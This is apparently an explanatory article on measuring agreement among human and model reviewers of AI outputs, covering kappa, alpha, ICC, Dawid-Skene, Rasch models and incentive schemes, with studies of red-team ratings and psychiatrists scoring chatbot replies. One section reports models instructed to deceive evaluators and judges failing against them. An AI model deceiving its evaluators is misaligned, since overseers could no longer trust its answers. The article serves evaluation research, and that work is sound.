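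Both versions treat every disagreement as equally serious, but on a 0–2 rubric, a 0 against a 2 is usually worse than a 1 against a 2. Cohen added a weighted kappa for ordered categories in 1968 (Banerjee et al., 1999, *Beyond kappa*).

Weighting disagreements by their size can change kappa a great deal. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives an example in which two neurologists reviewed the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg and put each in one of four categories for multiple sclerosis: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or absent. They agreed on only 64 patients, or 43%, and ordinary kappa for those figures is 0.21. But 64 of their 85 disagreements were only one category apart. If each disagreement is weighted by the square of its distance, so that being two categories apart counts four times as much as being one apart, kappa rises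 to 0.52.

Agreement measures often weight disagreements by the squared distance between scores, but this doesn't suit every rubric. If a chatbot's reply needs a 2 to pass, squared distances give a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same weight as one between 1 and 2, even though only the second affects whether the reply passes.

Krippendorff's alpha covers most of these situations with one formula. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

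α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings paired at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure difference, such as by counting any mismatch for unordered categories or squaring the distance between scores with equal steps. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095 because chance would have produced nearly as much agreement.

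Alpha also allows for missing ratings, which is useful when contracted raters each see only part of a batch. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items but leave 7 of the 48 ratings blank. An item with only one rating is excluded because there is no other rating to compare it with. Alpha is 0.743 if the five possible scores are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Readers therefore need to know the type of scale when interpreting alpha, because it can change the conclusion.

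In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose alpha as the standard measure because of this flexibility. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio agree that weighted measures like alpha may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but warn that the values of weighted measures are even harder to interpret.

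### The ICC, and how much extra reviewers help

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It rests on splitting each score into the overall average, the effect of the output, the reviewer's general strictness, and a remainder, which includes random error and that reviewer's particular reaction to that output. The ICC is the share of variation that comes from real differences between outputs. If V stands for variance, the values for one reviewer and for the average of k reviewers are:

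ICC(2,1) = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(strictness) + V(remainder)]

ICC(2,k) = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + (V(strictness) + V(remainder)) / k]

In the intraclass correlation ICC(2,1), the 2 refers to a design in which every reviewer scores every output and the reviewers are a sample from a larger pool. The 1 means that the coefficient describes the reliability of a single reviewer's score. If differences between outputs contribute a variance of 1, differences in reviewer strictness contribute 0.4, and the remaining variation contributes 0.6, then ICC(2,1) is 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the combined variance from strictness and remaining variation from 1 to 1/3, so ICC(2,3) is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

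The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer directly from the single-reviewer value R:

reliability of the average of k reviewers = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

With R = 0.5 and k = 3, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take nine reviewers, so each additional reviewer helps less than the one before. The formula applies when the added reviewers are about as reliable as the original ones and all the reviewers' errors are independent. The errors of three specialists from the same laboratory may well not be independent.

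Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise choosing the version of the coefficient that matches how the ratings will be used. If three psychiatrists score the trial batch but only one will score each output afterwards, the developer should report the single-reviewer value. The choice can make a large difference. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average across listeners.

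The ICC has its own version of the prevalence problem. If the developer improves the model until its replies are much more alike, and the variance between outputs falls from 1 to 0.25, ICC(2,1) drops from 0.5 to 0.2 even though the reviewers are just as careful. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can reflect too little variety among the items rated. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 30 varied cases and three raters.

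### When reviewers differ only in strictness

Alpha can fall close to −1 when one reviewer is consistently harsher than another. If one reviewer gives every output a 2 and another gives every output a 4, their ratings of the same output never match, but two ratings drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time. Alpha is therefore −1 + 1/N for N outputs, which is −0.9 for ten outputs and −0.99 for a hundred.

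Krippendorff describes alpha values below zero as a sign of systematic disagreement or sampling error. Here, alpha is near −1 even though neither reviewer reacted to the outputs or to the other's scores. A reader might wrongly infer that the reviewers looked at the same evidence and drew opposite conclusions. Kappa and ICC(2,1) are both 0 in this case, which is perhaps less alarming.

Alpha can also be strongly negative even when reviewers rank the outputs identically. Suppose a strict reviewer gives half of a large batch a 1 and the other half a 2, while a lenient reviewer scores every output three points higher. They agree completely about which outputs are better, but alpha calculated with squared distances is about −0.8. On a large batch, this alpha is negative whenever the constant gap between two reviewers is more than twice the standard deviation of either reviewer's scores.

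Calculating the ICC in two ways can detect this. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so it counts differences in strictness as error. A consistency ICC ignores them because its formula leaves out V(strictness). For the strict and lenient reviewers, the consistency ICC is 1 and ICC(2,1) is about 0.05. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing the two because a higher consistency value reveals a systematic difference between raters.

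The Winnipeg records show a milder form of the same problem. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 of the 149 patients as certain cases of multiple sclerosis, and the New Orleans neurologist only 44. A developer may be able to correct for such a gap or close it by rewriting the rubric. The gap may not matter if the developer only wants to know which of two replies is better and the same people score both, but it matters a great deal when a score decides whether a reply passes.

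### Cut-offs are conventions

Researchers usually use one of a few published scales to turn a coefficient into a word such as "good" or "moderate". The table shows four of these scales and the label for a value of 0.65 on each. It gives Krippendorff's limits as *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies them.

| Scale | Written for | Ranges | Label for 0.65 |
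|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Cicchetti | Kappa and ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.67 unreliable; 0.67–0.79 tentative; 0.80 and above reliable | Unreliable |

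The scales apply to different coefficients, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but people often use them interchangeably. SUBESCO, for example, gives Cicchetti's ranges and credits them to Koo and Li, whose own ranges are stricter. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", and Koo and Li say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

A developer who wants a flattering label can also choose whichever coefficient gives the best one. According to *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022), the choice of coefficient can change the label for a single data set from poor to almost perfect. Choosing the coefficient before collecting the ratings would prevent this.

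The margin of error also matters, particularly for the small expert groups that developers tend to use. In an example from Koo and Li, three raters score 30 cases and the ICC is 0.932, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.879 to 0.965. Koo and Li would call this reliability "good" to "excellent" because of the interval, although the ICC alone would suggest "excellent".

It seems more sensible to base the required level on what the scores are for. A reliability of 0.6 may be enough to compare the average scores of two models over thousands of outputs, because random errors largely cancel out. It is much too low for deciding whether a single laboratory protocol is dangerous enough to stop a release. An overall figure can also hide where reviewers disagree. They might agree closely on English replies and hardly at all on Portuguese ones. Artstein advocates using agreement studies to explore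 such patterns, not just to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

### What agreement cannot show

Reviewers can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake, and no agreement coefficient can distinguish these cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies encourage self-harm, but 30 of the 50 use slang that neither reviewer knows. Both reviewers flag the other 20 and nothing else. They agree on every reply, so kappa is 1, its maximum, even though they missed 60% of the replies that encourage self-harm.

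Adding a third reviewer with the same gap would not help. If three reviewers each made independent errors on 20% of outputs, a majority vote would be wrong on only about 10%. If they all made the same errors, the vote would still be wrong on 20%, and their perfect agreement would make the result look more trustworthy. Statistical models that estimate each reviewer's error rates can have the same problem when reviewers share errors.

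Calibration can make this worse. When reviewers discuss practice items, they may correct misunderstandings, or they may all adopt the view of the most confident person. Agreement rises either way, so the developer needs evidence from outside the group to tell which happened, such as a check against known facts or a review by people with a different background who haven't seen the group's scores.

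Low reliability limits how valid a score can be, as Ten Hove and colleagues point out. In classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a single reviewer's scores could correlate with actual harm at no more than about 0.71. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises that maximum to 0.87, but the actual correlation could still be zero if all three are scoring the wrong thing.

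Developers should not always try to remove disagreement. When competent psychiatrists differ over how to answer a suicidal user, a narrower rubric might raise their kappa because they would be scoring something simpler than good care.

### Asking the same reviewer again

The developer can show a reviewer the same output twice to find out whether a disagreement comes from settled views or guesswork. Koo and Li call this intrarater reliability, the variation in one rater's measurements across two or more trials. The developer mixes some old outputs into a new batch weeks later, hides the original verdicts, and calculates kappa or an ICC between the reviewer's earlier and later answers.

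Medical researchers have long compared reviewers' judgments with their own earlier ones. The neurologists in the multiple sclerosis study had examined their own patients in person, and later reclassified the records without seeing their earlier diagnoses. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* (2024) compared experts' first and second readings of scans of artificial hips and knees, and also compared the experts with one another.

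Two reviewers who shared a standard and differed only through occasional slips would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. With a 5% chance of a slip each time, both rates would be about 90%. If each reviewer repeats 90% of their own verdicts but they agree with each other on only 70%, much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Averaging the scores would hide that difference, so the developer should look at the rubric or ask the reviewers for their reasons. If the reviewers repeat only 70% of their own verdicts, the question is probably too vague or the work too tiring, and asking more people or rewriting the instructions may help.

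For repeated scores, Koo and Li recommend measuring absolute agreement, not just consistency. A reviewer who ranks the replies in the same order in May and June but scores each one a point lower in June hasn't applied the same standard both times.

Reviewers may look more consistent on this test than they are if they remember a striking conversation and repeat their earlier verdict. They may also look less reliable than they are if they change a verdict for a good reason, such as having since learned what a slang term means. A reviewer who gives every output a 2 will repeat every verdict perfectly, so the developer should also check that the scores vary with the outputs.

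## Statistical methods for judging and merging reviewers without an answer key

Agreement coefficients show how consistent a group of reviewers is, but not which reviewer to believe about a particular output. Several statistical methods estimate that from the reviews themselves. Each replaces the missing answer key with an assumption about how reviewers make mistakes, so a developer needs to know what the assumption is and what happens when it's wrong.

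### Estimating error rates from the labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known method. Their problem was patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the true answer. For outputs that are either safe or unsafe, the method has four steps:

1. Guess a label for every output, usually by majority vote.
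2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how often each reviewer passed an "unsafe" output or flagged a "safe" one, and what share of all outputs is "unsafe".
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output is unsafe.
4. Go back to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, and stop when the numbers settle.

From the second round on, an output with a 28% probability of being unsafe counts as 0.28 of an unsafe output and 0.72 of a safe one.

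Step 3 is easiest to follow with a single output. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe. An expert catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, while each of two contracted raters catches 60% and wrongly flags 10%. The expert calls this output unsafe and both raters call it safe. The calculation multiplies the chance of each kind of output by the chance of getting these three verdicts on it:

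Unsafe: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144

Safe: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0365

The probability that the output is unsafe is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0365), or 28%. A majority vote would have passed it. The developer should escalate the output if letting an unsafe one through would be more than about three and a half times as bad as doing another review.

The expert's flag has so much influence because experts rarely flag safe outputs. It multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 18 (0.90 / 0.05), while each rater's pass divides them by only 2.25 (0.90 / 0.40). A rater's flag would have counted for more than a rater's pass, multiplying the odds by 6. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that ordinary weighted voting gives a person's flags and passes the same weight.

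Someone who flags 90% of outputs without reading them has no effect on the result, because the flag is equally likely whether or not the output has a problem. A reviewer who is always wrong would be as useful as one who is always right, once the calculation has identified the pattern. Raykar and Yu's *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* proposes a score that is near zero for people who label at random and near one for good annotators. A rough version subtracts a reviewer's rate of wrong flags from their catch rate, which gives 0.85 for the expert and 0.50 for each rater.

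Passonneau and Carpenter tried Dawid-Skene on a task in which people chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They collected up to 25 crowd labels per sentence for 45 words, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. Most sentences received a high-confidence label, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. This is encouraging for crowd review, but the confidence figures come from the same calculation as the labels, so they depend on the same assumption.

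### When reviewers share a mistake

Dawid-Skene assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth. Under this assumption, if an output is unsafe, one rater missing it does not make the other more likely to miss it, so the calculation could multiply 0.40 by 0.40.

Suppose instead that a vendor trained both raters on the same faulty instructions and they always give the same verdict. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe. The raters catch 60 of these and wrongly flag 90 safe ones, and the expert is as accurate as before. The raters outvote the expert whenever they disagree, so the first guess is their shared verdict. Measured against that guess, the raters make no mistakes, while the expert seems to catch only 39% of unsafe outputs and to wrongly flag 9% of safe ones. The next round doesn't change these estimates, so the developer is left with two apparently perfect raters and one apparently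 poor expert, and the estimates fit the labels exactly.

If the developer knew that the raters always gave the same labels, it could count them as one reviewer. The probability of "unsafe" in the earlier example would then be 47%. It could also set the expert's error rates in advance, using check items with agreed answers. Both remedies need information that isn't in the labels.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even when the reviewers have never met, because some outputs are harder than others and people tend to miss the same ones. Suppose unsafe outputs are evenly divided between plain and coded language, and each rater catches 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the coded ones. Each rater catches 60% overall, but two raters both miss the same output 25% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*,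 argue that Dawid-Skene fails to reproduce the patterns found in real rating data, and add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad, and how easily people can guess it. These terms should help when difficulty varies, but not when all the raters hold the same false belief.

The number of reviewers also limits what a developer can estimate from the labels. With two reviewers there are five unknowns: the share of unsafe outputs, and a miss rate and a false-flag rate for each person. Their verdicts can form only four patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide three independent numbers, too few to determine the error rates. With three reviewers there are seven unknowns and seven numbers, which is just enough for an estimate but not enough to test the assumption that reviewers err independently. With four there are nine unknowns and fifteen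 numbers, so the developer can start to check whether errors are correlated. Even then, an estimate with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped throughout would fit the labels equally well. The developer therefore has to assume that most reviewers are right more often than not, and Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the method fails if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers.

Model graders are a severe test of independence, because they may have learned from similar data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

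effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to get about 94% right. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than the majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority vote on another of Kohli's data sets, but it never came close to the accuracy expected of independent judges.

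The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better, but a developer would need the answer key to identify it. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, since the most highly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six. That comparison may overstate the value of human panels, because it draws ten labels at random for each item and so cannot detect misconceptions that particular people repeat across items.

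### Separating strictness from difficulty

Dawid-Skene works with categories and is awkward for graded rubrics, where a common problem is that one reviewer is simply harsher than another. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces to Linacre's work in 1989, estimates that harshness directly. For the chance of a reviewer giving a score of k rather than the score just below it, the model states:

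log odds = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the reviewer − height of the step to k

Suppose a criterion has only pass and fail, and its difficulty and step are both zero. With a lenient reviewer of severity −1, an output of quality 1 has log odds of 2, so it passes 88% of the time. With a strict reviewer of severity +1, the log odds are 0, so the same output passes 50% of the time. The software estimates all the quantities at once from many such verdicts.

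This works only if the developer has raters score some of the same replies. If one rater scores only the Portuguese replies and another only the English ones, low Portuguese scores could come from a strict rater or from worse replies. Having both score even a modest shared batch links the two scales.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a model of this kind to separate the quality of AI outputs from the severity of their raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one version to human raters of summaries and another to model raters. The separate fits give each scale its own zero, so a severity of 0.5 for a human rater isn't directly comparable with 0.5 for a model rater.

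*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) avoids that difficulty by placing model raters on a scale already set by people. The study used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had scored on ten questions, from whether the comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. The paper calls a rater severe if they have a high bar for calling something hateful, so the most severe raters flag the least. All nine main models tested were less severe than the median person. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation of 0.52).

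A single severity figure left out much about how each model graded. Compared with what their general severity would suggest, the models applied the overall "hate speech" label more freely but were mostly less likely to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Asking the questions in reverse order made most models stricter about choosing more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. Correcting each grader by one fixed amount would leave these differences in place.

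Sachdeva and Boudol also found a fault in the violence question that the agreement coefficient among the models (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758) didn't reveal. On a working scale, each step towards "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than the last. The steps for this question were out of order, which suggests that the five answers didn't mark increasing degrees of anything.

Statisticians differ over what to do when ratings don't fit a model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that in the Rasch tradition, poor fit is evidence of a problem with the questions or the raters, and the analyst should fix those rather than the model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* is part of a line of work that changes the model instead, on the grounds that the standard version treats all raters as equally consistent and their severity as constant, when both may vary in practice. The Rasch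 approach seems more useful to a developer still writing its rubric, because it shows which criteria to rewrite. Someone analysing ratings already collected from raters who tired over a long shift may have to use the more flexible model.

Both versions measure severity relative to the other people in the data or to a chosen reference group, so neither can determine how strict reviewers ought to be. If every reviewer is too lenient about fasting advice, the estimates will show no problem.

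### Choosing whose judgment to predict

The Rasch correction removes differences in strictness, whereas *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the differences and makes the developer choose whose views count. The method starts with a data set that people from several groups have labelled. The developer then chooses the make-up of an imagined jury, for example four clinicians, four people who have been through a suicidal crisis and four members of the general public. For each new output, a machine-learning model predicts how individual labellers would vote. It draws many juries with the chosen make-up, averages the predicted votes within each jury and takes the median of those averages. The developer sees the result and a breakdown of the jurors' predicted decisions.

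Suppose 80% of one group would object to a reply, compared with 20% of everyone else, and the group supplied 10% of the labels. Pooling all the labels gives an objection rate of 26%, but reserving half the seats on a jury for that group raises it to 50%. Pooling also implies a choice of jury, with its makeup determined by who happened to sign up for the labelling work.

Jury learning lets a developer see whose judgment a score reflects, which Dawid-Skene and a majority vote do not, but the developer still has to decide who should be on the jury. The verdicts are also predictions of how people who never saw the output would judge it, and they are likely to be least reliable for groups with few labellers and for new kinds of failure. Asking a few real members of those groups to judge a sample of outputs would show how far to trust the predictions.

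### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Often the developer only needs to know how common a failure is, so individual verdicts can stay uncertain. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine a small, trusted sample with many machine predictions, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. The method works just as well when the cheap labels come from contracted raters instead of a machine.

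Suppose cheap reviewers flag 8% of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. On another 400 outputs, which experts also review, the cheap reviewers miss 20 that the experts call unsafe and wrongly flag 8. Their flag rate on those 400 is therefore too low by 12 outputs, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe rate among the 10,000 is 11%.

The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically move if the developer drew new samples, combines two variances. The variance of the flag rate from cheap review is 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000. The variance of the correction is (28/400 − 0.03²) / 400, because cheap review and the experts disagreed on 28 outputs. The square root of their sum is 1.34 percentage points. The 400 expert labels alone would also give an estimate of 11%, but with a standard error of 1.56 points. Reducing that to 1.34 points with expert labels alone would take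 about 145 more of them, an increase of about 36%.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400, so even unlimited cheap review would only reduce the standard error to 1.31 points. If the cheap reviewers were worse, missing 30 and wrongly flagging 18, the correction would still be 3 points, but the standard error would be 1.75 and the developer would do better to ignore their reviews.

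The version of the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) guards against that by giving the cheap labels an adjustable weight. A weight of zero uses only the expert labels, and any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. In the original example, a weight of about two thirds lowers the standard error to 1.26 points, as adding about 54% more expert labels would.

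Such savings may be limited when a model does the cheap review. Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the trusted labels needed by more than half. A developer using last year's model to grade this year's would therefore probably still need experts to provide at least half as many labels as before.

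The method depends on choosing the 400 at random from the same kind of outputs as the 10,000. The psychiatrist in the Lisbon example reviewed only the 30 replies on which two raters disagreed. Her rulings can't correct the failure rate for all 200 because they contain no information about replies that both raters wrongly passed. A random sample can also miss rare failures. If one output in a thousand is unsafe, a random 400 will contain no unsafe outputs about two thirds of the time.

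The calculation also treats the experts' verdicts as correct. The 11% estimates the percentage of outputs these experts would have flagged if they had read them all, and its standard error doesn't account for mistakes the experts have in common.

### Paying reviewers for honest reports

The methods so far assume that reviewers report what they think. A contracted rater who earns the same for any answer may be tempted to pass everything and finish early. Economists have designed payments that reward honest reports even when nobody can check them.

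Peer prediction rewards a reviewer according to how well their report helps predict a colleague's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a peer prediction rule for AI models. The score is the log probability of the colleague's answer given the reviewer's answer, minus its log probability without the reviewer's answer.

Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe, and two reviewers each catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. Each reviewer flags 12.5% of all outputs, but 53% of those the other has flagged. If both flag an output, each scores log(0.53 / 0.125), or 1.44. If only one flags it, each scores −0.62, and if both pass it, each scores 0.06. A reviewer who believes an output is unsafe can expect to score 0.47 by flagging it and −0.30 by passing it. One who believes it is safe can expect a higher score by passing it. Each reviewer therefore does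 better by reporting honestly, provided the other does too.

Reviewers can gain by coordinating if the developer fixes those payments in advance. Two reviewers who flag everything will each earn 1.44 per output, compared with an average of about 0.07 for honest work. Recalculating the probabilities from the actual reports removes this reward, because a flag that was certain anyway has no predictive value and scores zero. In the setting that Qiu and colleagues analyse, no other stable arrangement pays anyone more than honesty does.

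But that result assumes reviewers have only their own honest opinion to go on. Real reviewers can also base their answers on easily spotted features of the text. If half the replies contain a helpline number and everyone flags the replies without one, each person's answer predicts the others' perfectly and earns 0.69 per output. Tired raters could each settle on this shortcut without conspiring. It seems hard to prevent this without including some outputs whose answers the developer already knows.

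In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People score points for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, and for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of reviewers find a reply dismissive, when everyone had predicted 15%. For their answers, those reviewers score log(0.30 / 0.15), or 0.69, and the rest score log(0.70 / 0.85), or −0.19. The method assumes that people take their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the reply dismissive will therefore expect the group to underestimate how common that view is, and so expect to gain by reporting it. This suits questions on which a minority may see something the majority doesn't.

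The scheme needs a large enough group of reviewers who start from the same background beliefs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train models out of telling users what they want to hear, notes that the size needed depends on those beliefs, which the scheme isn't given. Fourteen biosecurity experts may well be too few. When the two rewards have equal weight, the group's scores add up to zero whatever its members report, so a group that agreed to always answer "safe" would earn the same total as an honest one with less work.

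Qiu and colleagues give the most direct evidence on AI evaluation, though they scored answers from models rather than human reviewers. They gave questions to several models, instructed some to deceive, and used a separate model to make the predictions. Peer prediction could separate honest from deceptive answers even when the predicting model was less than a hundredth the size of the others. A model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. This gives peer prediction an advantage if developers have to evaluate systems more capable than any judge they trust.

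The method performed much worse where safety reviewers would most need it. Averaged by subject, its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because background beliefs differ more outside science. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive, although the method often worked better with a smaller predicting model.

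*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a related approach in which models rank one another's anonymised answers, without any payment for honesty. For human reviewers, the proofs show that honesty is a stable strategy if they understand the payments and try to maximise them. To find out whether a rater paid by the batch would behave that way, the developer would need to run an experiment, paying people under the scheme and including outputs whose answers it already knows.

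## Studies in which several reviewers rated the same outputs

When several people rate the same AI outputs, a developer can see how much a score depends on who gave it. Agreement varies widely between studies. In one 2026 study, three psychiatrists hardly agreed on any of the qualities they rated, but in another that year, six clinicians agreed fairly well about conversations with suicidal users. Much of the difference seems to come from how many disagreements the rubrics had resolved before rating began.

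### An early test with crowdworkers

In Anthropic's first large red-teaming exercise, crowdworkers attacked its chatbots and rated their own success. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, checked whether other people would give the same ratings. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two versions of a model, one only prompted to behave well and one trained to do so with human feedback. Three freelance reviewers read each conversation and rated, from 0 to 4, how successfully the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad".

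Fleiss's kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers together was 0.32, which is low partly because the measure doesn't account for how far apart two scores are. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. Attackers claimed success about 35% of the time across the whole project. If the reviewers' rate was similar, a kappa of 0.55 means two reviewers gave opposite verdicts on about one attack in five.

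That isn't very surprising, since Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so each person had to decide what counted as bad. They also doubted that all the crowdworkers knew enough to judge some attacks, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. The labels alone don't show whether a disagreement came from a difference of opinion, ignorance or carelessness.

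### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had experts rate AI responses using a detailed rubric. They wrote 90 messages from invented users, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions. For each risk they varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

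Three certified psychiatrists then rated the 360 replies. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric, scoring practice replies and discussing where they differed. After that they worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply. The rubric had eight factors, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the screen showed the full description of every score beside the reply.

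The table gives the reliability of a single psychiatrist's score, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
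| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All of these ICCs are "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. The psychiatrists also seem to have distinguished fewer than eight qualities when scoring. Their ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the rubric's distinction between the two had little effect in practice.

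Jafari and colleagues report that reviewers disagreed most about the highest-stakes risks. They measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the panel's average. It was 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest of the ten risks. The gap between suicide and ADHD is about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Comparing one of the highest categories with the lowest makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is, unless the researchers chose the pair in advance.

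The individual replies support this somewhat better. Seven of the ten replies that divided the psychiatrists most concerned suicide or self-harm, which were only two of the ten risks. But the psychiatrists agreed poorly on every subject, and which subject it was made only a modest difference.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly let it pass if it couldn't. B cared whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe reply could fail by being so cold that the user closed the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot lacks information about how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to, C wanted replies to state the chatbot's limits plainly. C gave high scores for boundaries only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional.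 For A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical outlooks and that more calibration would not remove it. The interviews make this plausible, but the design can't establish it. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from one person's generosity in scoring. The psychiatrists also explained their scores after giving them, and people easily find principles to explain what they have already done. A second set of ratings would be the most useful additional evidence. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, as the researchers acknowledge, so the study can't show whether C would have given the same scores a month later.

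### What the negative alpha means

Boundaries had an alpha of −0.203, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Jafari and colleagues call this disagreement worse than chance and write that when one rater scored high, others "systematically scored low".

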